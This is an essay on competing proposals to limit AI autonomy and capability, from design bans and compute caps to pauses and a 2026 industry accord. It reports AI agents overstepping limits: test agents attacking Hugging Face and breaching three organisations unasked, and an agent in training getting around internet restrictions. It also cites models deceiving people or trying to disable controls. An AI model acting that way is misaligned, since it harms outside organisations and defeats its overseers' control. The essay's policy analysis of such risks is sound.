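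Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. They answer that governments could restrict nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. If a government relied on keeping capable models scarce, one cheaper training method could undo its policy and leave the country unprepared. They would focus on resilience instead, for example by finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work.

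The argument works best if AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adjust. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, but they conceded that regulators might act too late if it came. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, objects that gradual early effects don't make AI a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who can use a new capability without first reorganising a company around it. Nor does slow adoption protect against an agent that does damage during a test. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to give machines more autonomy is strongest.

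### Two bans with nearly the same name

Mitchell and colleagues would have developers limit autonomy when they design a system. They examined how 14 values are affected as a model gains control over its program. Greater autonomy can make an agent more efficient and helpful, but it also brings risks to both. For privacy, safety and security, they conclude that autonomy adds to the risk. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

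They based their analysis on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, so it gives a reasoned list of risks but doesn't measure how often they occur. They also found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That claim was easier to make in early 2025 than it is now that programmers routinely leave agents to write and run code.

Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so whether the objection applies to a particular agent depends on its constraints. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds a copy of the project and has no network connection, can write any code, but the code can't reach anything outside the sandbox. On a programmer's laptop with permission checks switched on, software blocks some of the agent's commands. The objection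 clearly applies only if the programmer switches off the checks and leaves the agent with saved passwords and an internet connection, because its code can then do almost anything the programmer could do.

On that reading, the ban would leave coding agents legal but outlaw a common way of running them, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. It would also mainly regulate deployment, even though the paper's title is about development, because the developer builds one agent and whoever runs it adds or removes most of the constraints. A law could still apply to developers by forbidding them to offer a setting that removes every constraint. But if a sandbox had an undiscovered hole, the agent would be less constrained than its operator believed, and the operator might find out only after the agent had escaped.

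Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, would instead ban fully autonomous systems, which they define as systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. Developing its own objectives puts a system at level 3 of a scale from 1990, above systems that pursue objectives set by others (level 1) and systems that adapt to changes around them (level 2). The researchers point to experiments in which leading models deceived people or, when strongly pushed towards a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. They want the ban to have no expiry date, because they think some of their arguments would hold however good the systems became.

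Some of their evidence is weak. They cite an OECD count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then, starting in February 2023, rose to more than 600. The rise began a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of it probably came from more people using AI and more journalists writing about it.

A harder problem for Adewumi and colleagues is that keeping a person in the process may slow down work that benefits everyone. They reply that people would have nothing meaningful to contribute if they were removed. That is a reason to value human work, but it doesn't show that oversight makes a system safer. They also let developers and others in each field decide what responsible oversight involves, so a company might claim to meet the requirement with a reviewer who has 72 seconds for each case.

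### Keeping capable systems as tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would bar systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three at once. Aguirre would allow a superhuman Go program because it is narrow, and could accept a very capable general system if it does little on its own. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and argues that scientists could use them to get most of what people hope for from AGI.

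In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes enforcement through strict liability. Companies that build or run a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be liable for the harm it causes, even if the victim could not prove the company had been careless. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it.

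Governments would also cap computing power at 10²⁷ total operations for training and running a model, and at 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the speed limit equals about 100,000 of those chips running at full speed. A system running at that limit would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days.

Aguirre admits that such caps would become less effective over time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a model trained within the cap could do what would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. The lower cap would affect many more companies, and cheaper hardware would make it harder to enforce.

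Passivity may be even harder to guarantee, because a customer can turn a passive model into an agent by adding a program that carries out its suggestions. Aguirre wants developers to prove mathematically that certain controls, such as a person's ability to shut the system down, will work, but today's methods can do this only for quite short programs and simple properties. He would also tightly restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can remove the models' safeguards.

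The proposals would treat the same systems quite differently, as these examples show. The judgements are approximate because none of the definitions is precise.

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Adewumi and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with a set task in a secure sandbox | Allowed, on their prose definition | Allowed | Allowed if its developer can show that the limits hold |
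| The same agent with unrestricted access | Barred | Not barred, but they want oversight | Strict liability if it is capable and general enough |
| Unsupervised agent that sets its own research goals but can use only fixed functions | Allowed | Barred | Probably allowed if it is narrow |
| Very capable general model that only answers questions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed below the computing caps |

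Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would try to keep autonomy out of the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that develops theories about the world and answers questions with probabilities, without having goals of its own. It could also serve as a safeguard by estimating the chance that another agent's proposed action would cause serious harm. Other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

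If it worked, this would separate much of a system's capability from autonomy. But as with any passive model, someone could have another program carry out the system's answers. The guard would also help only where developers agreed to use it, and a company in a hurry might not agree.

### What a year's delay is worth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the rise in capability itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the events of the summer had persuaded him. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and agents at OpenAI had carried out a cyberattack nobody had asked for.

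Amodei proposes slowing AI development rather than halting it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from existing models.

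Barnett and colleagues think delay would do more harm than good. They argue that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. They expect it to bring cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, an unprecedented period of invention and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Each year of delay would deny these benefits to people alive now.

The disagreement about delay depends on how many people an AI disaster could kill and how much a delay would lower its chance. For a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of the about 60 million deaths each year, so that a year's delay would result in 20 million more deaths. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the delay saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by eight billion). If the worst plausible disaster would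 kill 80 million people, the delay has to lower its chance by more than 25 points.

So a small chance of extinction can justify a delay, provided that developers use the time to reduce that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the calculation, because they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. Barnett and colleagues list the benefits of automation without discussing the chance of losing control of it. Aguirre accepts that waiting would delay cures, but argues that people can still build AGI later and may not be able to undo a disaster caused by rushing.

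The main difficulty with Amodei's plan is getting others to join. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Global Times had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Yet China would have to join the final step of his plan.

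Some critics also suspected a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing. A slower race could protect the companies already in front. That is a good reason to let outsiders check what Amodei's company does, even if he is right about the danger.

### Too early to know, too late to change

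The Collingridge dilemma affects all these proposals. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, so it is hard to change. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars worried a great deal about the dust they raised on untarred roads, but it could hardly have planned for suburbs reachable only by car.

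Rules on deployment deal with the first half of the dilemma, because people can use the technology, see what goes wrong and then write rules about it. But people also come to depend on the technology as they use it, which makes it hard to change. If a firm has let an agent handle its purchasing for three years, it may no longer employ anyone who knows the suppliers. Limits on capability deal with the second half, because nobody relies on a system that doesn't exist. But legislators have to guess where to set those limits, since they can't know whether 10²⁷ operations is too many or whether a stricter cap would have prevented a useful medicine.

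Aguirre would accept the risk of guessing wrong. He writes in *How to not build AGI* that deployed systems are extremely hard to roll back, and that a company that has paid to develop one will be under enormous pressure to use it. If he is right about that pressure, a plan to build everything and then decide what to release gives society less control than it seems to.

The time available may also be getting shorter. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He describes political institutions as very slow by comparison. The EU's 16-month postponement of its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit is an example of this slowness.

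Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. For AI agents, that could mean permissions that expire unless a regulator renews them, trials in a few places first, and enough trained staff to take the work back. Reversing a permission can be hard even for a regulator with the legal power to withdraw it, as the exemptions for flying Cessna Citations with one pilot showed.

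### Use before release

Deployment includes use inside the company that built a system, but many rules apply only once the company offers it to others. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A company may therefore use its most capable agents internally for months before most regulators examine them.

This internal use is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. The figures are uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. People supervised the work, but the agents were helping to build their successors, and no customer or passer-by could have noticed a mistake.

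Amdahl's law limits how much this could speed up research. If 26% of the work took no time, the remaining 74% would limit the whole process to about 1.35 times its former speed. If the share reached 90%, the limit would be ten times. Leading a task still takes time, so the real effect is smaller. But each further increase in the share would speed up research more than the one before, leaving legislators less time to respond.

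The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could help, because they would see how a company trains and uses its models before release. OpenAI has promised to admit them too. The Indian Express lists their tasks as verifying that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. These tasks don't include stopping a training run, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily could later ask them to leave.

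### Models that anyone can copy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a law required January's most capable agents to request approval, then by May anyone with enough hardware might be able to run an equally capable agent that doesn't request it.

Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most and use it to argue against restricting capability. The gap is also a problem for deployment rules that depend on the developer's settings. Rules that bind the user are less affected. A Californian employer that dismisses someone through an open-weight agent will still have to follow the state's new law, and a bank can still hold a payment for confirmation. Criminals will ignore rules on users, so protection against them has to come from secure systems and checks on dangerous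 materials.

Open-weight models also complicate a slowdown. Suppose the leading companies are four months ahead and halve their rate of progress while the others continue at full speed. The others would catch up in eight months, or in four if the leaders stopped completely. The others might slow down too, since some of them learn from the leaders' models and publications, and Amodei wants stronger protection against such copying. But an agreement among the leading companies would not be enough to gain Amodei's extra year or two.

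Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no compromise fully resolves the question of how widely to share powerful models. Keeping them in a few hands might help contain an out-of-control system, but it would also concentrate economic and political power. Making them widely available would spread that power, but nobody could then recall a dangerous model. Because rules on use can't undo a mistaken release, publishing a model's parameters needs more caution than selling access to it.

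### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

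Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies' agents were being tested, so a rule for released products only would not have covered what they did.

These incidents challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions, and that one that behaved badly would fail those earlier tests. The agents misbehaved in tests, but the tests weren't sealed off, and other organisations suffered. The developers then responded much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, by stopping some of the work and tightening their controls. The incidents don't show that such agents could cause a catastrophe, though Amodei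 forecasts that more capable ones could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to 12 months.

The attacks depended on the agents' capability, but also on the access they had or managed to get. Regulators could therefore respond without limiting capability, by extending rules on autonomy to wherever an agent runs, including training and testing, where the most capable agents first operate. They could require secure isolation, outside monitoring and prompt reports of any escape. This would be enough only as long as the isolation worked, and a more capable agent is likely to be better at finding weaknesses in it.

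### Pausing by choice

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training intended for deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

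On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training at the company again got around a restriction. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

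These decisions count against the strongest claims of inevitability. A leading company in an intense race gave up weeks of training and a planned product because its agents were hard to control. Barnett and colleagues could answer that a delay of weeks doesn't change where the technology ends up, and nothing that happened in 2026 refutes their view of what happens over decades. But delays give people time to improve safeguards, and the companies showed that they can impose delays on themselves.

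The pauses are much weaker evidence that society is in control. OpenAI and Anthropic acted after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI, for example, said it would restart the training it paused in September once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic had already loosened its commitments. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's title, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), gives the reason. The company still paused some work that summer, so a company can pause without having pledged to. But under the new condition, Anthropic might continue development when the race is closest, which is also when its rivals are least likely to stop.

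A government could remove some of that pressure by holding every company to the same limits. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord accurately, since it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still find problems that a company had missed or hidden. But the accord gives no one the power to take away a company's permit, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did with Cruise.

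Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation. He argues that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and societies do, and so is unlike a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. Part of the risk, he writes, depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to do so in the summer and autumn of 2026.
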